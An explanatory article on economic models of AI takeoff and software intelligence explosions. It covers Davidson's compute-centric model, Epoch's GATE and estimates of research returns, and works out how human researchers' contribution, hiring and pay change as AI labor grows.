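# Human researchers in AI takeoff models and scenarios, and what the models imply for hiring and pay at AI labs

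## How models turn research work into AI progress

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to far exceeding human ability. Economists and forecasters study it with quantitative models and with detailed scenarios such as AI 2027, which tells, with dates, how events at a leading AI company might unfold. All of these models and scenarios need to assume how much human researchers add to AI progress today, and how much they would still add once AI systems can do most of their work. The assumption also matters for the job market, because a lab has much more reason to hire people and pay them well if its progress still depends on scarce researchers than if it can run AI systems in their place.

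Models differ in where they start and end takeoff. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower concept, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software (algorithms, training methods, code) while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also holds the number of human researchers fixed and counts only acceleration that lasts.

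### What people at an AI lab do

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own AI development, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the model's training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea to try. An experiment here usually means training or testing a model with one thing changed, such as the data or the training recipe, to see whether the model performs better.

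New employees fix problems that others have reported, such as a broken button. More experienced ones get a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve a team. The research organization Epoch AI tried to list all of this work in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modelled on the US government's database of occupations. The paper lists over sixty tasks in six categories, including monitoring training runs for problems and maintaining large clusters of chips. Epoch AI made the list partly because the usual tests of AI ability miss much of what research involves, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

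Takeoff models greatly simplify research work. Many represent it as a single quantity of research labor, while the more detailed ones separate coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Management at Anthropic now includes directing software as well as people. Engineers there direct and review code that Claude writes, and type much less of it themselves.

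### From research effort to progress

A research production function is a formula that turns research inputs into a rate of AI progress. Most models measure progress by software efficiency, written here as A, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

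Now let R stand for research effort. The crudest rule would make the growth rate of A proportional to R, so that twice the researchers bring twice the growth. The economist Charles Jones corrected this rule in two ways in a 1995 model of innovation, and most takeoff models have inherited both corrections:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, accounts for duplication. Researchers working in parallel pursue some of the same ideas and wait on the same results, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, twice the researchers give about 1.4 times the growth.

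The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. Tadepalli points to easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same team produces. With λ at 0.5, the lab would then need four times the research effort to return to its old growth rate. A human team of constant size slows down whenever β is above zero.

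The ratio λ/β is what matters over the long run. It gives the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles, and for software, later models call it r, the returns to software research. Estimates vary widely across fields. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey of the growth literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reports an estimate of about 1/3 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which means research effort must double three times for technology to double once. The same reasoning gives about 5 for semiconductors and a figure above 1 for AI software, though neither estimate allows for spillovers from other fields.

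Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom's method estimates the ratio λ/β but not whether both numbers are high or both are low. Two fields with the same ratio could therefore differ greatly in how much one more researcher adds this year, which depends only on λ. A lab deciding whether to expand its team would want to know λ, but historical data mostly provide the ratio.

The equation becomes a takeoff model when AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI workers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement then raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if β is larger. The condition λ > β is the simplest form of r > 1, and it has no term for human researchers.

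### Combining people with AI labor

Between today's labs and that endpoint, R includes both people and AI workers, so a modeler has to decide how to combine them. The simplest way is to add them up, counting each AI worker as some fraction of a person. Tadepalli objects that this lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI.

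Economists handle this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. For people H and AI labor M, with equal weights, it is

R = [½ × H^ρ + ½ × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarce input limits output.

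A hypothetical lab starts with human labor and AI labor both at 1, so its research output is also 1. It then increases its AI labor tenfold without hiring anyone.

At σ = 2, ρ is one half, so the formula averages square roots. The square root of 10 is 3.16, its average with 1 is 2.08, and squaring that gives research output of 4.3. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the formula averages reciprocals. The average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55, which inverts to 1.8. The gap between the two labs widens as AI labor grows. A hundredfold increase in AI labor raises the first lab's output to about 30, but the second lab's output can never exceed 2, however many AI workers it runs, because human labor limits it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the inputs in the second case "weak links", since even unlimited output of one leaves the total finite.

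Besides labor, labs need experiment compute, the chips on which they run experiments. It is a large input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A modeler can put experiment compute into a CES function too, but papers then use σ for two different quantities, the substitutability between labor and experiment compute and the substitutability between people and AI labor. Even if AI workers were excellent replacements for a lab's staff, the lab could still stall because it lacked the chips to test their ideas.

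Nobody has established that research follows a CES curve. Cunningham and colleagues think the true shape depends on how humans and AI systems differ, which they say researchers understand poorly. They would rather measure the percentage by which research speeds up when AI capabilities rise by one percent, and track it over time. This is a sensible way to judge whether progress is accelerating now, but it helps less in predicting how much people will matter after another tenfold increase in AI labor. It is hard to make that prediction without some assumption about σ.

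### Marginal product, hiring and pay

The marginal product of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. Suppose one more researcher would bring a lab research worth $2 million a year. The lab gains by hiring at any salary below that, so it keeps hiring until the next person is worth no more than the going rate. In a competitive market, rival labs that want the same person push the salary up towards $2 million but not beyond it, because a lab that paid more would lose money. A production function for the speed of research therefore also implies a prediction about jobs.

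The table shows results from the CES example, again with AI labor growing tenfold and the number of people staying the same. Values in the third and fourth columns are relative to a starting value of 1. The fourth column adds duplication at λ = 0.5, so it shows how one more researcher affects the pace of progress at a given level of software efficiency. The last column is the share of the research labor budget that goes to people if every input is paid its marginal product.

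| Case | Research output | One more researcher: added research output | One more researcher: added progress (λ = 0.5) | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 9% |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 24% |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 91% |

In the third column, more AI labor never makes a researcher less valuable. Trammell and Korinek derive this result for any two inputs under constant returns to scale (where doubling both inputs doubles output). A researcher's value can rise even while people's share of the budget collapses, as happens at σ = 2.

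When duplicated work means that extra research effort brings diminishing progress, a researcher's contribution rises with AI labor only if λ is larger than ρ. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, ρ = 1, so a researcher's contribution falls whenever λ is below 1, but if they are complements, ρ is negative and the contribution always rises. Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition for wages in an economy with a fixed supply of land. At an AI lab, a fixed stock of experiment compute could have the same effect as land, because AI workers and people would compete for the same chips.

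Marginal product also depends on how many people the lab already has. If the lab in the example hired ten times as many researchers to match its tenfold increase in AI labor, the third column would be 1.0 in every row. People can be indispensable as a group and still earn ordinary salaries if enough people can do the work. High pay requires that few can, which is one reason it matters how much researchers differ in ability.

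So far, only the amount of AI labor has grown, with σ fixed. But progress also lets AI do new tasks, and may eventually change σ. In one of the models Trammell and Korinek survey, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while automation spreads, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and then fall to a low level once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek consider the rise robust, but think the fall depends on how the last stage of automation unfolds.

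### Four roles for people

Takeoff models differ mainly in the role people have in the production function and how long they keep it. Most models give people one of four roles.

Some models treat human researchers as one input to research effort alongside AI labor and compute, and people count for less as the other inputs grow. Davidson's compute-centric model works this way, and it also covers partial automation, hardware research and rising spending on compute.

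Some models treat the human workforce as a starting condition that sets the initial pace of progress before AI replaces it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* begins once AI systems have fully automated AI research. Even then, human researchers would not necessarily lose their jobs. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI able to do the research at equal cost might not be used for it, because of slow adoption or regulation.

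**Lasting bottleneck.** Research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI never takes over all of them. In Tadepalli's model, the people who do the remaining tasks limit total research, even with unlimited AI labor. That limit rises as the human-only share of tasks shrinks, so progress can still accelerate if the share shrinks fast enough.

**Manager of AI workers.** People stop doing the research and direct AI systems that do it, as in AI 2027. The AI Futures Model, a later quantitative model, comes close to this in its middle stage, when AI has taken over coding and people still supply judgement. A manager's marginal product depends on how many AI workers one person can usefully direct. Anthropic expects that number to be limited, because human review will hold up AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

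## Compute-centric models: researchers as one input among several

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to estimate how long takeoff would last. The model is compute-centric, meaning that what an AI system can do depends on how much effective compute went into training it. Human researchers raise effective compute by designing better chips and algorithms. As AI systems improve, they take over more of this research until people do none of it.

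### Three production functions

Davidson built on Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which used comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at steady rates. Davidson made those rates depend on research spending and let AI do part of the research before it could do all of it, as he explains in a summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

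*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out a mathematical model built on three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital (such as buildings and equipment), human labor and effective compute, and AI performs some share of the tasks. A larger economy buys more chips, hardware research increases the computation that a dollar buys, and software research reduces the computation needed for the same results. All three raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks in the next time step.

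CES functions are awkward to work with, so in the full *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson explains the model with a simpler form in which σ equals 1. For software research it is

R = H^(1−a) × M^a

where R is research input, H is the number of human researchers, M is AI labor (measured by the effective compute that runs AI workers) and a is the automated share. With no automation, research input equals the number of people. With full automation, it equals AI labor. When AI does half the tasks, doubling either the people or the AI labor multiplies research input by 1.4.

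Hardware research also needs equipment for testing materials and chip designs. Davidson gives capital 30% of the weight in this research and splits the rest between human and AI labor. In the full model, a fixed fraction of research tasks also requires physical compute, which better software cannot increase.

Davidson puts r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, at 1.25. The equivalent figure for the computation that a dollar of hardware buys is 5.2. He based the software figure on image recognition, where the efficiency of algorithms grew by about 52% a year between 2012 and 2020 while research inputs grew by 20%, a ratio of about 2.5. He halved that ratio because researchers get quick feedback on an image-recognition test, and he expected slower progress towards a kind of AI that nobody has built.

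### When AI takes over a task

Each cognitive task has a threshold, the amount of effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do it. Davidson's best guess for AI that can do all of them is 10^36 arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run of 2022 used about 3 × 10^24. He puts the threshold for 20% of tasks at one ten-thousandth of the full amount, but there is little evidence for this 10,000-fold gap. Comparing chimpanzee and human brains suggests a much smaller gap, while the spread in difficulty between language benchmarks suggests a larger one. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he writes that he would not be surprised by a tenfold or a hundred-million-fold gap.

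The model's code calculates the thresholds for other shares from these two numbers. According to a critic's reading of the code, Davidson's best guesses give roughly the following values.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed for training (operations, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

Automating a task requires a large enough training run and enough compute to run AI workers in such numbers that everyone who used to do the task is better employed elsewhere. Davidson finds that the second requirement rarely delays the automation of research, because few people work in it. He also assumes that AI able to do every task would be about 60 times as productive at research as a person, since it works faster, does not sleep and can be a copy of the best researcher.

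When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks and spread their time evenly over them. If 1,000 researchers divide their time among ten equally important tasks, each task gets the work of 100 people. Once AI takes over two tasks, the other eight get 125 each, and once it takes over five, the remaining five get 200 each. This treats researchers as interchangeable and able to switch from writing code to choosing experiments without losing productivity.

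Much of the early benefit of automation comes from researchers moving to the tasks that remain. In his summary post, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. Spreading the same people over fewer tasks would by itself put 1.25 times as many on each remaining task in the first case and 1.67 times as many in the second.

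### The research workforce and "wake-up"

Davidson set the size of the research workforce and its growth rates by hand. Growth speeds up once, at what he calls "wake-up", when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies realize how much money and power AI could bring. The *Takeoff speeds report* places wake-up no later than the point when AI produces tens of trillions of dollars a year. By one critic's account, wake-up occurs in the model when AI can automate 6% of cognitive labor.

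| Workforce | People in 2022 | Yearly growth before wake-up | Yearly growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.6 million | 20% | 25% |
| Hardware research | 16 million | 7% | 17% |

These are continuous rates, so growth of 25% means 28% more people after one year.

Davidson himself judges the headcounts to be 10 to 100 times too high. He multiplied the world's population by the fraction of world output that goes to such research, although researchers earn far more than the average worker. Elsewhere in the report he puts the number of high-quality AI software researchers at 20,000. He argues that the error matters little, because training compute nearly always decides when AI can take over a task. Progress in the model also depends on the percentage growth of cumulative research, so a workforce that is too large throughout can still give the right pace. But the model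 can't be used to estimate how many researchers a lab or the industry needs.

The growth rates have somewhat better support. Davidson drew on Tamay Besiroglu's count of machine learning paper authors, weighted by national salaries. Adjusted for inflation, it implies that research inputs grew by 20% a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, and by 36% in language processing. Davidson suspected these numbers were too high and took 20% as the existing trend. For hardware after wake-up, he looked at earlier surges, such as the growth of US defense research by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962 and of Nvidia's research spending by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. He thought finance, physics and materials science had enough able people for chip research to double its workforce every three or four years.

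Davidson estimated the 25% for software as growth in spending after inflation, and assumed that researchers' real salaries would rise by 2% a year. That leaves 23% for growth in the number of researchers, though the simulation has their number grow by the full 25%. The 2% looks low for a market where every large company and government is trying to hire the same researchers.

Faster hiring also takes a long time to show up in results. Progress depends on all the research ever done, and one year's recruits add little to decades of work. Davidson calculates that if hardware research spending suddenly began to grow by 17% a year, the price of computation would take more than ten years to fall at the matching rate. He adds in his summary post that new people may need years before they can contribute at the cutting edge.

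Wake-up changes the supply of compute far more than the supply of people. After wake-up, Davidson expects the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run to grow by about 75% a year, and the total number of chips by about 22% a year. The share of the world's compute that runs AI workers on software research climbs quickly to about 10%. After five years, the software workforce would be 3.5 times its original size with wake-up and 2.7 times without it. Davidson worried that he had been too cautious here, since he allowed hardware spending to grow faster but not to jump.

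### How long takeoff lasts

With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20% of cognitive work around 2036 and all of it around 2040. A Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges, gives later dates. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, counting only runs that reach full automation before 2100.

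Davidson's probabilities combine the model's results with his judgement, and he calls them "not robust". The table shows the probabilities from his summary post for takeoffs of different lengths, if full automation arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if full automation needs 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
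| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The middle column measures the time from automating 20% of AI research to automating all of it. That takes longer than the same step for the world's cognitive work, because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it already does more than 20% of AI research, which speeds up progress. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research and production makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

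Newer data bring the dates forward. Davidson's 1.25 for software rests on an estimate that image-recognition algorithms became twice as efficient every 16 months, and his summary post cites a later Epoch AI estimate of 10 months. If research inputs still grew by 20% a year, the same calculation, with the same halving, would give returns of about 2. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, returns of 2.5 bring full automation forward by about three years, so returns of 2 would bring it forward by somewhat less.

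According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which also far exceeds the factor of 1.4 a year that Davidson expected from software after wake-up. But GPT-2 is one fixed target, and Davidson halved the image-recognition figure for that reason. A change in the compute needed for full automation would matter more. The last column of the table shows a 70% probability of a takeoff in under three years if 10^31 operations would be enough for full automation.

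### Criticism of the Full Takeoff Model

The most detailed criticism starts from an odd result in Davidson's model. When a critic raised the compute needed for full automation a thousandfold, to 10^39 operations, and left the amount for 20% automation unchanged, wake-up came about two and a half years earlier. These settings describe a world where the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought and the easy ones are unchanged.

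This happens because the code fills in thresholds by extending a single curve through the 20% and 100% points, so stretching the top of the curve also stretches the bottom. The threshold for 5% automation falls from about 4 × 10^30 operations to about 3 × 10^29, and AI reaches the 6% that triggers wake-up sooner. Research hiring also speeds up sooner, only because the last tasks have become harder. When the critic rewrote the code so that thresholds below 20% depended only on the 20% figure, the effect disappeared.

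The critic's other objection is harder to answer. Davidson concludes that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival, because weaker AI systems have more time to help with research. He gets this result by changing only the gap between 20% and full automation in the model, but real causes of a slow takeoff would probably affect other inputs too. For instance, if AI struggles with certain research tasks, AI labor may also be a poorer substitute for the people who do them, and full automation could come later.

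Davidson had already conceded part of this. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the method for filling in thresholds "pretty hacky" and describes many of the other numbers as wild guesses. It also says that small changes to the thresholds hardly affect the results. That is a fair answer to small errors, but the critic's example uses a gap of ten million, which is within the range that Davidson said would not surprise him. The estimate of about three years is more useful as an illustration of how quickly the feedback could work than as a forecast, and the wake-up date deserves even less trust.

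Another weakness, which Davidson has also acknowledged, is that companies in the model do not weigh costs against future profits when deciding how much to invest. He based the growth of research spending before and after wake-up on historical comparisons, so a lab's hiring never responds to what another researcher would be worth to it.

### GATE: research as an investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, replaces those fixed growth rates with investment decisions. It has three modules. The AI development module converts spending on chips, factories and research into effective compute. The automation module uses that compute to calculate what share of labor tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them. The macroeconomic module then calculates output, part of which pays for more AI.

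In GATE, an imaginary social planner chooses investment every year to give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The model has no wake-up moment. In the basic version, the planner knows the future and can start investing well before AI is profitable, though adjustment costs make it expensive to build up chips and other capital too quickly. Users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation takes, which investors then learn about from results. They can also have the planner invest too little in research because some of the benefits go to others.

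*GATE* models two extremes for displaced workers. They either move smoothly to tasks that AI cannot yet do, as in Davidson's model (perfect reallocation), or leave the labor force for good (complete displacement). Epoch left out intermediate cases because workers would then have to choose their next task partly by guessing when AI would automate it too. Both extremes describe workers across the whole economy. Applying them to AI labs requires assuming that a displaced programmer can do other research work as easily as a displaced clerk can find another office job.

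GATE is much less informative about researchers themselves. Epoch's overview describes hardware and software research by the money invested in it and doesn't count researchers separately. If research spending grew by 25% a year and salaries rose by 2%, a lab that spent it all on salaries could increase its workforce by about 23%. If salaries rose by 15%, it could increase its workforce by only about 9%. Any use of GATE to predict hiring therefore needs an assumption about researchers' pay.

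Using a planner also removes competition between labs, so no lab in the model raises pay to win researchers from a rival. Epoch chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the AI industry is organized. Epoch also lists other simplifications, some of which affect how long people stay useful. In the model, automation does not create new tasks, and a single number represents all progress in algorithms. If AI research keeps producing new kinds of work that people do better at first, the fixed list of tasks makes people dispensable too early.

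### The human share of research input

In Davidson's simple formula, the human share of research input is 1 − a, the share of tasks that people still do, regardless of the amount of AI labor. If every input earned its marginal product, people would receive 80% of the research labor budget when AI did 20% of the tasks, and 10% when it did 90%.

The growth of research input likewise equals (1 − a) times the growth of the workforce plus a times the growth of AI labor. Davidson assumed that the workforce grows 25% a year and AI labor about 100%. At 25% automation, AI adds 25 percentage points of growth, as much as the whole workforce added before automation began. People's contribution has shrunk to 19 points by then, so the two are equal earlier, at 20% automation. Davidson thought bottlenecks would push the crossover to around 35%.

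Bottlenecks arise because the full model uses CES functions with σ below 1. In reply to questions about the model, Davidson explains that once AI automates a task, output on that task rises steeply and the task becomes less important to production, while the scarce tasks that people still do become more important. The table compares the simple formula with a CES version at σ = 0.67, Davidson's best guess, assuming equally important tasks and 100 times as much AI labor as human labor.

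| Automated share of research tasks | Human share, σ = 1 | Human share, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

With bottlenecks, people keep most of the share until AI does more than four-fifths of the tasks, and then lose it quickly. More AI labor delays this loss. If there were 10,000 times as much AI labor as human labor, people would still have a 79% share when AI did 90% of the tasks.

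At full automation, human researchers' share of research input is zero in both versions. Davidson guesses that doubling software efficiency would take 4 million researcher-years at that point, which is 200 years of work for his 20,000 high-quality researchers. A hundred million AI workers could do it in weeks. At his growth rate of 25% a year, the number of human software researchers would still roughly double over a three-year takeoff.

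## Software intelligence explosion models: researchers as the starting condition

Software intelligence explosion models start where the Full Takeoff Model ends, when AI can do all AI research, and calculate what happens next. Tom Davidson worked on both kinds of model. He wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with Daniel Eth for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wrote the follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, with Tom Houlden.

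Human researchers affect these models' results in only two ways. Their past work shows how quickly AI software gets harder to improve, and the pace they have reached is the baseline that AI labor multiplies. After that starting point, the number of people a lab employs makes almost no difference.

### Why r has to be above 1

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model in which AI researchers write "papers" that let the same chips run more AI researchers. One AI researcher starts out writing one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two AI researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four AI researchers write in 4.5 months. The workforce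 keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so the explosion fizzles.

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the previous one. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so something outside the toy model has to stop the process before then. Progress stays steady only if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

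The same reasoning works with r, the returns to software research. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The effort needed for each successive doubling grows by that factor too, while the AI workforce only doubles. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, this gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is above 1, the result is below 1 and progress accelerates. This is the same condition as λ > β, since r = λ/β.

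Eth and Davidson consider two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, so progress could be fast for a while even as it slows down. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimating r from the work of human teams

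Nobody has yet observed r for AI systems doing research, so the estimates come from the years when people did it. The method, also used for Davidson's earlier figure of 1.25, is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI found that image-recognition algorithms became twice as efficient about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and used the number of researchers in the field as a measure of effort. Its median estimate for r is 1.4, which implies that effort doubled roughly every 12 or 13 months. Davidson's figure also came from image recognition, so the two estimates aren't really separate evidence.

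*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes similar estimates for three areas of AI research. These estimates are the main evidence on r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper's 22 authors include Eth and Davidson as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

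| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming (an optimization method) | 1.1 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | not given |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given |
| Three areas of AI research (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 |
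| AI efficiency on a fixed set of tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. Chess and logic solvers also have little to do with modern language models. For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary, unpublished analysis by Epoch AI, which put r at least as high as in image recognition. Eth and Davidson's own best guess was about 1 to 4 when compute grows alongside research effort, and about 0.5 to 2 when compute is fixed. The lower range applies to a software intelligence explosion, which takes place on fixed compute, and under that range progress might or might not speed up.

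Another difficulty is that the estimates of r for AI research track the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. More efficient training could instead produce a more capable model that does more research per copy. Chan and colleagues get the same condition in that case by assuming that effective research labor grows in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They say nobody knows whether research yields similar returns in the efficiency of training and of running a model.

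### A lab with 1,000 people and 100,000 AI workers

How much people matter at the start depends on how many AI researchers a lab can run. Chan and colleagues estimate this from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all of that capacity for research, but even 1% of it would equal 200,000 researchers, while leading labs employ thousands of people.

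The first AI systems able to do all AI research could need far more compute than that. Eth and Davidson consider a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Human researchers might still supply half the effort at that stage, but their share would fall to 1% after only about seven doublings of AI labor.

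The table describes a hypothetical lab whose 1,000 researchers work alongside AI labor equivalent to 100,000 researchers. AI labor doubles each time software efficiency doubles, and the first doubling takes a month. The calculation adds human and AI labor as perfect substitutes and ignores duplicated work.

| Doublings of AI labor | AI labor (researcher equivalents) | Human share of effort | Months elapsed at r = 1.4 | Months elapsed at r = 0.7 |
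|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 0.25% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.03% | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 102 million | 0.001% | 4.8 | 53.5 |

The human share halves with each doubling, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The value of r affects only how soon the next halving comes. If the lab hired another 1,000 people at the start, it would finish the first doubling about seven hours earlier.

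Effort in this lab has grown about a hundredfold, but Eth and Davidson expect a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months with human researchers, and guess that it would double every one to two months once AI takes over, which is three to six times faster. If the AI workforce is a hundred times as large as the human one, the duplication exponent λ must be between 0.2 and 0.4, meaning that AI researchers would duplicate much of each other's work.

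The last two columns would change with so much duplication. At λ = 0.3 and r = 1.4, ten doublings would take almost eight months instead of five. Training could also slow progress, because large runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that labs could use part of each improvement to shorten the next run. A lab that became 30 times as efficient at training could cut training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model.

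Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about 17 months after full automation. They average the results for the three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. A λ above 1 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If r stays at about 1.4, their formula gives about 23 months at λ = 1 and 44 months at λ = 0.5. However, they start from the pace that human researchers have already reached, without an initial jump from adding millions of AI workers. Such a jump would make progress faster from the first month.

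### The ramp-up to full automation

Davidson and Houlden have AI's contribution build up gradually on the way to full automation, because no lab will go from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 101,000 overnight. Their estimate of how far and how fast software would then improve depends on the initial speed-up, the value of r and how far software is from its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years happening in that time.

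The formula from Davidson's earlier model, R = H^(1−a) × M^a, shows what people would still contribute during a ramp-up in automation. In the next table, H is 1,000 people and M is AI labor equivalent to 100,000 people. Both stay fixed, and only the automated share, a, changes. The table calculates the pace of progress with λ = 0.3, which is consistent with the three- to sixfold jump that Eth and Davidson expect.

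| Automated share of research tasks | Research input (researcher equivalents) | Human share | Pace of progress (people alone = 1) | Extra pace from doubling the human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100% | 1.0 | 23% |
| 25% | 3,200 | 75% | 1.4 | 17% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 50% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 75% | 32,000 | 25% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0% | 4.0 | 0% |

Halfway through the ramp-up, progress is already twice as fast as with people alone, and a larger human team still makes a noticeable difference. The speed of the ramp-up therefore determines how long adding people continues to help, which matters more for human researchers than anything that happens after full automation.

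When full automation begins after a ramp-up, a given amount of AI labor also produces slower growth than it would after a sudden jump, because labs have already found some of the easier improvements. But the ramp-up only delays the replacement of researchers, whereas in task-based models some research tasks always need people.

### Is past progress a good guide to r?

The main problem with estimating r from historical data is that compute grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may have come from larger training runs or depended on them. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones without it. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower on fixed compute than the historical data suggest. Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for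 compute reduces the returns about threefold, to below 1. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, so growing labor alone has only a third of the effect of growing both.

Fixed compute may be less of a limit than this implies. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, run each experiment with less compute, or work on ideas that need little testing. In practice, labs would also keep buying chips. Eth and Davidson hold the number of chips constant to isolate the effect of software, and they expect hardware growth to make an intelligence explosion more likely. Hardware growth supports the case for rapid progress but not for a high r, because part of the acceleration would come from the new chips.

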